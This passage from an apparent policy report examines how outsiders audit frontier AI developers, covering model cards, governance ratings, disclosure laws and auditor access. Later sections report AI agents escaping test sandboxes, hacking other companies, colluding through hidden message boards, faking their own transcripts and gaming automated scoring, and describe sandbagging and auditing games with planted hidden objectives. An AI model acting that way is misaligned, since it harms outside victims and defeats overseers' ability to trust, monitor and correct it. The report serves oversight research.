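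The card for Thinking should at least have explained why its results also applied to Pro. They might apply if Pro only runs the same model for longer. But OpenAI had tested the Pro version of GPT-5 separately for biological risk, because extra computing power can raise scores and the model was already close to a threshold, so it knew that the difference could matter.

Google had a similar dispute in February 2026 over an update to Gemini 3 Deep Think, which scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Google first told the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later said it had also run additional tests. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model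 card, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. Outsiders could not check this because nobody had published which model version Deep Think used.

Anthropic now publishes a system card with each release and, at regular intervals, separate risk reports covering all its models. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a transparency report for each frontier model they release. But according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill set no standards for these reports, so a company could publish on time and still leave out most of the information listed in STREAM.

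A card published on release day also comes too late to inform outsiders about risks from a company's own use of the model before release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praises OpenAI for strong external testing and recommends that the company evaluate these risks before employees use a model widely.

### Open-weight and closed developers

If a developer releases the weights, outsiders can run many safety tests, but the developer may give them little help. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that safety sections often contain general warnings, such as "may generate harmful content", without describing the tests or the failures those tests found. People who build on such a model can't tell which of its safety behaviours came from the original developer and which from later changes.

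The amount of safety language in these cards depended more on the developer than on the model's popularity. Cards from Meta and Google used more safety terms than those for Alibaba's Qwen. Counting terms is a crude measure, since a statement like "we did not test for biological risks" would also add to a card's count.

Developers that release more of a model don't reliably do better at safety reporting. In the EvalEval review, Ai2, which publishes its data and code, averaged 0.60 for its reporting on social impacts, below OpenAI's 0.74. Among other developers that had released weights, Meta averaged 1.18 and Mistral 0.32.

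Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) argue in *EvalSafetyGap* that audits should report access to the model, the developer's disclosures and the model's measured behaviour separately. They used public evidence to score four closed and six open-weight models from 0 to 1. Llama 4 scored 0.52 for resisting 100 attempts to get past its safeguards, compared with 0.37 for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude scored higher for transparency and ease of auditing, at 0.84 to Llama's 0.50. Combining these results into an overall "safety" score could make a model look safer because its developer writes better reports.

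The paper's numbers illustrate this problem but shouldn't be used to rank the models, because they come from tests with different methods. Eight of the ten scores for resisting 100 attempts, including Llama 4's, were indirect estimates, according to the paper.

Even good data would need careful interpretation. Researchers may find more failures in an open model simply because they can examine and attack its weights in ways that are impossible through a company's website. A closed developer may publish more test results because it employs more people to run tests and write them up. Scoring ease of testing separately from documentation lets readers see when a model is easy to test but poorly documented, or the reverse.

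### Hazardous details and spoiled tests

The strongest reason to withhold parts of a safety test is that they could help an attacker. A test of whether a model can plan a biological attack, for example, may outline one. Publishing a test's questions can also spoil it, because later models may be trained on them. These concerns help explain why IBM was the only company in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index to let outsiders repeat its risk tests, which cover less dangerous subjects.

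McCaslin and colleagues let a developer leave sensitive details out of the public report and give them instead to an independent body, such as a government AI institute. The developer loses no points for the omission if that body confirms in the report that it has seen the details.

The developer can also publish one question with the dangerous parts blacked out and state how difficult it is compared with the rest. The Claude Opus 4 report, for example, includes a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons, but readers could not tell whether the questions required the model to recall facts or to solve problems. A single example would have shown this without spoiling the test.

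A reviewer's confirmation that they received the details is worth much less if they had no chance to question them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time.

Developers also withhold information that has nothing to do with weapons. Anthropic removed many measures of how much AI speeds up the company's own research from the public version of its August 2026 risk report, calling the measures sensitive. The company may have good reasons, but readers can't weigh them unless it states whether each cut protects the public, the test or its business.

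### Reports that are too long

The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, and few readers will finish it. Important facts can get lost in documents like this. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its report on GPT-5.3-Codex that it was activating the safeguards associated with a high cybersecurity risk. According to Gallagher, it did not acknowledge until page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the standard in its own safety framework. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the stricter safeguards were not required because the model had not shown that it could work independently for long periods. The company has also said it has no definitive test for this ability and relies on indirect ones.

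A report's length is a poor measure of its quality. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counted eight pages on frontier risks in Google's 17-page model card for Gemini 2.5, yet of the three developers, Google had the worst reporting under STREAM.

A summary that includes unfavorable results is a better remedy than a shorter report, which would make the results harder to check. Anthropic's summary for Mythos 5.1 does this fairly well. It states that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and was less honest under pressure. STREAM includes a three-page template, which would let readers find the same facts in the same place in every report.

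### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. It could refuse harmful requests more carefully than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. So a developer could describe such a test in full and still publish a misleading result.

The problem mainly affects reassuring results. A model can hide an ability by answering badly, but it can't easily fake one it lacks, so a high score on the RNA test is still informative if the answers were not in its training data. A low score might mean that the model lacks the ability, refused to answer or was sandbagging, or that the testers did not try hard enough.

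Developers can look for signs of sandbagging and publish what they find. Anthropic's card has sections on it and on the model's internal workings, and the company reports that its monitoring found no sandbagging. It also reports that the version without safeguards still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks, and that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Both findings make it harder to rely on a low score.

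STREAM's checklist has no separate item for whether the model recognised that it was being tested. A new item could require developers to state how they checked for this, what they found and which results it might affect. Readers would still have to decide how much to trust the check, since a model that hides its abilities well might also hide the signs that it is doing so.

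## Audits of company governance disclosures

Finding a danger in testing matters only if someone at the company acts on it. Governance disclosures are what a company publishes about who decides how to respond, what rules they follow and who can object. The table lists the main kinds and what each usually leaves out.

| Disclosure | What outsiders can read | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
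| Safety framework | The dangerous abilities the company tests for, its thresholds and its planned response | Whether the company met its own conditions before a release |
| Release authority | Which officer or committee reviews a model | Whether anyone overruled the reviewers |
| Board and ownership | The directors, the legal form, special voting rights | What the directors knew and how they used their powers |
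| Whistleblower policy | Reporting channels and protections | How many people used them and what happened next |
| Incident reports | Incidents the company chose to publish | Incidents it missed or kept private |
| Promises to governments | The text of the promise | Whether the company kept it |

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they commonly include conditions for halting development and plans for internal and external oversight.

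### Policy and practice

An auditor can check a file by opening it, but can't tell from reading a whistleblower policy whether managers protect the people who use it or push them out. Nor can an auditor tell from reading a framework whether anyone consults it before a release.

Legal structure is easier to check because companies also have to file records with the state. xAI registered in Nevada as a benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose, but gave up that status in May 2024. A year later, it was still describing itself in court as a benefit corporation. Outsiders can also check who sits on OpenAI's boards. Its 2025 agreement with California's attorney general required the nonprofit that controls the company to add one director who does not also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website, reports that the nonprofit did so six weeks before the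 deadline, which left nine of its 11 directors on both boards. The site concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements but not the intent. A list of directors is enough to confirm the first point, but the second is a matter of judgement.

Most claims about conduct have no such public record behind them. In November 2026 the California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI over its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had told the public it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but learned of the attack only when the victim reported it. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). The court has not ruled. If the allegations are true, even someone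 who had read everything OpenAI published before July would have misunderstood how it supervised its models.

### The AI Safety Index

The broadest rating of company conduct is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators in six domains. It also sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered.

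Seven outside experts read the evidence and graded the companies from A to F, though not every expert graded every domain. They could give each indicator as much weight as they liked. The institute averaged their grades for each domain and then averaged the domains. Governance, as defined above, falls mainly into three of them:

| Company | Overall | Governance and accountability | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
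|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C- | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

The numerical scores are more informative than the letter grades because the institute appears to round down. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C because it missed the C+ cutoff by 0.02, and one page of the report still lists its grade as a C+.

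The expert reviewers noted that OpenAI lets its leaders override its Safety Advisory Group. The institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release over executives' objections. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic's February 2026 policy, for instance, replaced binding commitments with industry-wide recommendations that the company does not promise to follow if others don't.

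The institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful and that it often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice. A low governance grade can therefore mean that a company has weak rules or that it has published too little for anyone to judge them.

### Promises to the White House

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. They split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each indicator on which it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent.

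Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17 per cent. But only one of the eight promises committed them to report anything publicly. A company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it would have scored zero, even though it had kept its promise.

Other points were too easy to earn. Fourteen companies got full credit for marking AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. All 16 earned a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to the same government-run consortium. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

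The two scorers initially agreed on 75.6 per cent of the scores, well below the rate for the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the promises. One promise, for example, was "empowering trust and safety teams", and only Google and Inflection earned that point.

### Ratings of safety frameworks

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposed criteria for judging the frameworks when only four companies had published one. A year later, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

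Each framework receives a score from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion, with "we will" scoring higher than "we may consider". Anthropic scored 34 per cent overall, OpenAI 33 and the Emirati company G42 24. The median was 18. A company that matched the best existing answer on every criterion would score 54, so most could improve considerably by adopting what others already do. The gap between the median and this best combined score was widest in governance, where the median was 20 per cent and the combined score was 75. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

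Comparing successive versions of a company's framework can reveal changes to its limits. An early draft of xAI's framework set specific thresholds for hacking ability. xAI then released Grok 4, which exceeded them, and the final framework a month later omitted them. Without the draft, outsiders would have had no thresholds to compare the model with.

Stelling and colleagues disclose three weaknesses in the ratings. Their organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework, which came third, though they published their reasons for all 780 scores so that readers can check whether they favoured it. They scored only companies' commitments, so a company can do well by making promises it never keeps. Anthropic's score is out of date because it applies to a policy the company replaced in February 2026.

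### Whistleblower policies

Whistleblowing is one of the few ways for outsiders to learn that a company is ignoring its own rules. The Future of Life Institute rated nine companies' whistleblower policies on 29 items, each out of 10. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. None of the other five averaged above 1.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a full policy. Much of Google's score comes from details it gave in the survey, so the score measures how good a policy looks to the institute, not how much the company had published for its staff and the public.

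All nine companies scored zero for tracking how well their whistleblowing systems work and for watching for retaliation after a case closes. Large companies in other industries do some of this. The institute notes that Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish yearly whistleblowing statistics. Similar figures from an AI company would be better evidence than a longer policy. However, a low number of reports could mean that little goes wrong or that staff are afraid to report.

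Meta got full marks for listing forbidden forms of retaliation but zero on whether its non-disparagement agreements exempt safety concerns. It also enforced such an agreement against a former policy director who wrote a critical memoir. An arbitrator barred her from promoting the book, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Employees deciding whether to speak up will probably give this dispute more weight than the policy, even though it was not about AI safety.

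### Do open models come from open companies?

The next table compares the three ratings with the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which includes some governance indicators. A dash means the company was not rated.

| Company | AI Safety Index | White House promises | Safety framework | Transparency index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 80% | 34% | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 83% | 33% | 35 |
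| Google | 2.01 | 77% | 20% | 41 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 67% | 21% | 31 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | – | None published | 26 |
| xAI | 0.65 | – | 16% | 14 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | – | None published | 32 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | – | None published | 18 |
| Amazon | – | 67% | 18% | 39 |
| IBM | – | 53% | – | 95 |

Anthropic and OpenAI take the first two places in all three governance ratings. The ratings are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate assessments would be. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's criteria and evidence in its own safety frameworks domain, and the White House study and the transparency index share two researchers.

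Meta scores higher than Google only on frameworks, and its one-point lead is too small to mean much. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework makes firmer commitments on some points, while Google's relies more on phrases like "if deemed necessary".

Releasing weights is not associated with disclosing more about governance. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai release the weights of leading models and average 0.64 on the AI Safety Index. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI keep their most capable models closed and average 1.90. However, xAI received a failing grade, so closed companies can disclose just as little.

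The gap may have more to do with where the companies are based than with whether they release their weights. Three of the four companies in the lower group are Chinese, and the institute points out that Chinese developers mainly follow binding rules and official standards, and seldom make the voluntary commitments that Western ratings count. This doesn't explain the low score of the fourth company, Mistral, which promised a safety framework at a 2024 summit in Seoul and has never published one. Mistral also discloses little about its models beyond the weights, as its 96th place in the European Open Source AI Index showed.

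IBM is the clearest example of a company whose ranking depends on what is measured. It disclosed more than any other company about how it built its model, but published evidence for only about half of its promises to the White House.

### Expert grades and yes-or-no indicators

A yes-or-no indicator works well for simple facts, such as whether a company has published a framework, but badly when a rule's force depends on its details. The transparency index, for example, gives a point for having a body that reviews models. The expert reviewers for the AI Safety Index also noticed whether that body can block a release.

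Outsiders can't retrace an expert's grade because the institute publishes the evidence, the averages and selected comments but keeps individual grades confidential. Readers can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or a split between an A and an F, and a company can't work out which change would raise its grade. By contrast, Wang and colleagues published a reason and a source for each of their 480 scores, so a company that disagreed could point to the exact line.

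The SaferAI method is a reasonable compromise. Its scorers use judgement, but they apply it to one narrow criterion at a time and publish the passage they relied on. Its remaining weakness is false precision, since two careful readers could easily disagree over whether a paragraph deserves 25 or 50 per cent. For most purposes, the best design would use yes-or-no indicators to record what exists and published expert reasoning to judge whether it has any force.

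### Whose view of risk?

Critics can fairly object that some of these ratings measure agreement with their authors. The AI Safety Index considers whether a company endorsed a statement the institute organised in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. It also considers whether company leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, how the company lobbies on safety laws, and whether it answered the institute's survey. A company that sincerely thinks the danger is exaggerated would lose credit for saying so openly.

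These choices lower the grades much more than they change the order. One of the six domains, existential safety, covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and no company got more than a D+ for it. Dropping the whole domain could reorder only Z.ai and Alibaba, which are almost tied, because the other published scores are too far apart. So someone who rejects the institute's view of extreme risk has reason to ignore its claim that the whole industry is failing, but still has reason to take the ranking seriously.

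Ratings of frameworks have the same problem in a subtler form. The Canadian company Cohere says its framework leaves out nuclear and radiological risks and AI that copies itself because it finds the research on their likelihood too immature. Stelling and colleagues quote this explanation, yet gave Cohere at most 10 per cent on the criterion for justifying exclusions. Even if they are right that the argument is weak, a measure of disclosure should credit a company for stating its reason.

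### Legal duties

The voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a lasting replacement, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Several partial replacements exist. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Companies can show that they comply with the EU AI Act's safety duties by signing the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. The Hiroshima reporting framework, which the OECD runs for the G7, is voluntary.

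| | Public | Regulators only | What companies may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Safety framework; a report on each new frontier model | Critical safety incidents; summaries of risks from the company's own use of its models | Trade secrets and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
| EU code | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Full framework and model reports; serious incidents | Commercially sensitive information and details that would weaken safeguards |
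| RAISE Act | Safety framework; model reports | Safety incidents | Much the same as in California |
| Hiroshima | Answers to a questionnaire | Nothing | Whatever the company prefers not to answer |

California requires a company that redacts part of a disclosure to describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and to keep the unredacted version for five years. This is better than an undisclosed omission, though readers still depend on the company's description.

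California gives companies 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to National Law Review. New York gives them 72 hours in ordinary cases. The EU code allows two to 15 days, depending on severity, and requires a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. None of these reports is public, and California will publish only yearly summaries that don't identify the companies.

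SB 53 sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation but mostly lets companies write the rules they must follow, so compliance depends heavily on what a company promised. In an early check of compliance, the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards OpenAI's own framework called for. OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident in our compliance". Stelling and colleagues say it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation of a framework.

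This gives companies a reason to write "may" instead of "will", because a vague promise is hard to break. The framework ratings create the opposite incentive by scoring vague language lower, but they carry no fines. The heading of California's November suit against OpenAI cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws but not SB 53, although unfair competition claims can rest on breaches of other laws.

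The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026, and it will judge companies mainly on documents that nobody else can read. Nobody verifies the answers companies give under the Hiroshima Process. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring independent audits. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI urged California's governor to add audits to SB 53 after the Hugging Face attack.

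A company may also lack a procedure for meeting a legal duty. In its 2026 survey response, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. SB 53 had made such reports compulsory months earlier.

### Anthropic's account of its own incidents

*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped supposedly secure test environments in 2026 and hacked into other companies. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September and published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* in September.

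The company had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic still judged that the models had behaved badly, because they pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted signs that the systems around them were real. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

The victims could have discovered the break-ins themselves, but they could not have learned most of the other details, because only Anthropic had the instructions it gave the models, the test settings and the full records of what the models did. Those records show whether a model was fooled by a badly built test or noticed the truth and carried on, two problems that require different remedies. The assessment is unusually useful because Anthropic published a conclusion that reflects poorly on its own models, when it could have blamed only the configuration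 error.

The assessment is still a self-report, because Anthropic decided where to look for incidents, which records to quote and how to interpret them. Its list of four incidents is also incomplete, since it does not include a separate one that British government testers reported.

SB 53 probably would not have required Anthropic to report these incidents. Under the law, an incident is critical if it involves death or injury from stolen weights or a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises that risk. A break-in that injures nobody qualifies only if the model was deceptive, and Anthropic had found no concealment. Whether the state learns of an incident therefore depends partly on how the company interprets its own records. The EU code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but those reports go to the AI Office,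 not to the public.

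## Access experiments and the needs of outside oversight

Anthropic's account of its own break-ins may be accurate, but readers cannot tell from the account alone. To catch a false claim or an omission, outsiders need evidence that the company did not select. They might get it from the model's answers, its weights, its training data, or the company's logs and staff, each of which can expose different errors.

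### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts access by how much of the system an auditor can see. The table uses the paper's terms but separates training data from company records, which the paper groups together.

| Access | What the outsider can do | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send requests and read the answers | Black-box |
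| Some internal information | Also see, for example, the probability of each possible next word | Grey-box |
| Internal states and weights | Examine any calculation inside the model, and fine-tune it | White-box |
| Training data | Search the data for test questions, private information or harmful material | Outside-the-box |
| Company records and staff | Read code, test results and logs, and ask people about them | Outside-the-box |

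An outsider can have a lot of one kind of access and none of another. Anyone who downloads gpt-oss has full access to its weights but can't see OpenAI's records. A company can let auditors run any analysis they like on its servers without letting them copy the weights. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access.

### The case against relying on queries

As of early 2024, publicly known outside audits of the leading closed models had relied almost entirely on queries. Casper and colleagues object mainly that queries can reveal failures but can't prove there are none. People can write far more prompts than anyone could test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

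They give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. With queries, the auditor can compare the model's answers to people who say they are liberal or conservative, but even if the answers match, the next question might reveal a difference. With access to the model's internal states, the auditor could train a small program to guess the user's politics from them. If the program failed, the model would probably have nothing to base its pandering on. This would be strong evidence, but auditors will rarely get it, because a capable model's internal states almost certainly encode what the user has just said.

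Access to a model's weights makes attacks easier to find, because a tester can calculate how each change to a prompt affects the answer instead of relying on trial and error with queries. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using open models, then tried them on the closed ones. Fine-tuning can also bring back harmful abilities that safety training had hidden. Auditors can use company records to see which tests the developer has already run and how it responded to bad results.

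To limit leaks, Casper and colleagues propose that auditors work through a restricted interface, in a secure room at the company, or under confidentiality and independence rules like those that bind financial auditors. They point out that a company's own employees may be the greater risk, since rivals regularly try to hire them.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for queries. Auditors can run the same test on a model of any design and repeat it easily. They also test the system that customers use, with less risk of leaks. The paper goes too far when it says the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. But it treats queries as the minimum for an audit, not the ideal, so the disagreement is mainly about when auditors need more access.

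### Auditing games

Researchers have since tested these arguments by planting a secret in a model and asking investigators to find it. An early example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model in that study had learned to game the scoring used in its training and to conceal this when questioned. Four teams investigated it without knowing the secret, and three found it.

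The result shows that investigators can sometimes uncover a model's hidden objective. It provides little evidence about which kind of access they need, because four teams and one model are too few to separate the effect of access from skill or luck. The same people also cannot repeat the game once they know the answer. The game included no models without a hidden objective, so it could not measure false alarms.

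*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added models that were not sandbagging. In this study, led by the UK AI Security Institute, one team prepared five versions of Meta's Llama 3.3. Two did badly on certain tests unless a password appeared in the prompt. The other three performed normally but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging.

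The investigators first had 160 working hours, in which they could question the models, read transcripts of the tests and use probes (small programs that look for signs of deception in a model's internal states). They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly labeling all three normal models as sandbaggers. They then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and classified two correctly, the same score they would have gotten by labeling all five as sandbaggers.

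Sheshadri and colleagues correctly cite this game as evidence that query access was insufficient, but the investigators also had access to internal states in the first round and still failed. The probes worked better than questioning, but the double negatives set off false alarms.

Fine-tuning worked better, and every sandbagging model showed its full ability after training on a single correct answer to a test question. Some models that weren't sandbagging also improved, so improvement didn't reliably identify the sandbaggers. But an overseer who wants to know how dangerous a model is may not need to know why its first score was low. Companies can offer fine-tuning through an interface without releasing the weights, as OpenAI did for GPT-3.5.

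Taylor and colleagues warn that models locked with a password may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag on their own. Their tests also had clear right answers, whereas a correct demonstration of how to develop a biological weapon would be much harder and more hazardous for an auditor to write.

### What AuditBench found about tools

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human investigators with an AI agent, which let them repeat the game thousands of times. They planted each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, in Llama 3.3 using four combinations of training methods. This produced 56 models, all of which they trained not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made up to ten guesses per attempt.

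With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent without using the target model's internals. It removed the usual chat format and had the target continue raw text from a wide variety of openings written by a second AI model. The next-best tool had the target write the *user's* side of a conversation. One model had learned to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback, and it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which exposed the behaviour.

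Tools that read or altered internal states did worse overall. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but slightly lowered it on the models with the strongest training against confession. A tool meant to make models more honest cut the success rate to 22.3 per cent, because the models reported faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

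These results weaken the claim that auditors with more access will find more. Internal access may still be useful, because the agent often had good evidence but failed to interpret it, and a better investigator might do more with the same tools. The planted behaviours were also narrow additions to a finished model, so they may be easier to find than a fault that develops throughout training.

The best query tools also needed more than a chat page provides, because an auditor can use them only if the company accepts raw text or lets the auditor write the start of the model's answer. A company could allow this without exposing its weights, so an audit report that states only "black-box access" omits the important detail of whether the auditor had either option.

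On the hardest group of models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Neither this trial nor Taylor and colleagues' game gave investigators the original training data or company records, so neither provides evidence about how much those would have helped.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited METR to investigate how the agents had behaved. The investigation tested whether outsiders can get the records they need. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work of three people, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

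METR had already listed what such an investigation would require, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The table compares that list with what METR got.

| What METR said investigators need | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | It could run GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents, but not the unreleased model behind the other 95 per cent |
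| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, most of them missing a small part |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Nothing, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

OpenAI first said that the agents broke in to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. METR concluded that their main aim was to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could fool it. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had been exchanging messages, and some had found ways to fake entries in their own transcripts. OpenAI's first account might lead a company to protect only the answers, but METR's findings suggest that it also needs to protect the scoring system and the logs that any later investigation would depend on.

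METR's check of how complete its evidence was may be the most useful part for future investigators. For the first two visits, METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR noted the gaps, and OpenAI provided a larger set chosen by a simpler rule. METR then took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had sent them. It estimated that its set covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the messages.

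A company can mislead investigators just by choosing which files to hand over, even if none are falsified. Tracing a random sample makes this much harder but can't rule it out, because OpenAI also supplied the copy of the message board. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board before OpenAI copied it, though they had gained enough control of OpenAI's systems to do so.

OpenAI limited METR's investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, although agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and broke further into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It also excluded its own investigation, its planned fixes and the effectiveness of its safeguards. METR could therefore say a lot about what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI had supervised them properly, a question central to California's lawsuit.

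OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report, and cut details about how the unreleased model was trained and used. METR said OpenAI made no important cuts beyond those noted in the report.

The investigators also depended on OpenAI's technology. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR caught several errors in the model's analysis and could not rule out that the model had lied.

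METR admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions in drafting and editing the report. It stands by its conclusions, but any investigator who needs another invitation has a reason to be tactful, even if the company never asks them to be.

### Open weights as a means of oversight

When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can examine it without being invited. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues that publishing weights extends oversight to civil society, regulators, researchers and companies that build on the model. These examiners can use the same tools as a real attacker. The developer can't end their access or veto their findings, and anyone who doubts a result can repeat the test. The auditing games are good evidence for this view, because Taylor and colleagues and Sheshadri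 and colleagues both built their test models from Llama's published weights.

The strongest objection is that the developer can't take the weights back; open-weight models have "no undo button", as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary*. If an examiner finds a dangerous ability in a downloadable model, attackers already have it too. The developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it. Özcan and colleagues also doubt that licences can prevent misuse, citing allegations that Chinese military projects used Meta's models despite a ban in the licence.

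The framework acknowledges that release is irreversible. This admission is somewhat more credible because Z.ai, one of the two organisations behind the framework, publishes the weights of its own models. The framework argues that only well-resourced attackers can run and modify the largest models, since this takes expensive computers and expertise. But the same requirements limit who can examine those models, so far fewer people can usefully examine them than can download the files.

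Weights also reveal almost nothing about the developer's conduct. According to Özcan and colleagues, Meta released what were then its most advanced models without publishing an assessment of them against its own safety framework. Outsiders could test the models themselves but could not tell whether Meta had. Open weights are therefore a good way to check claims about how a model behaves, but a poor way to check claims about what its developer did. They are also least likely to be available for the models that most need examining, because a responsible developer would not publish the weights of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

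### Vetted access

A company can instead show its secrets to a few trusted outsiders. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some safety information would help malicious users or has commercial value, so the public should rely on evaluators who see that information and publish their conclusions. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially or operationally.

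METR's earlier work for Anthropic shows that invited reviewers can be critical. In May, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research in one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

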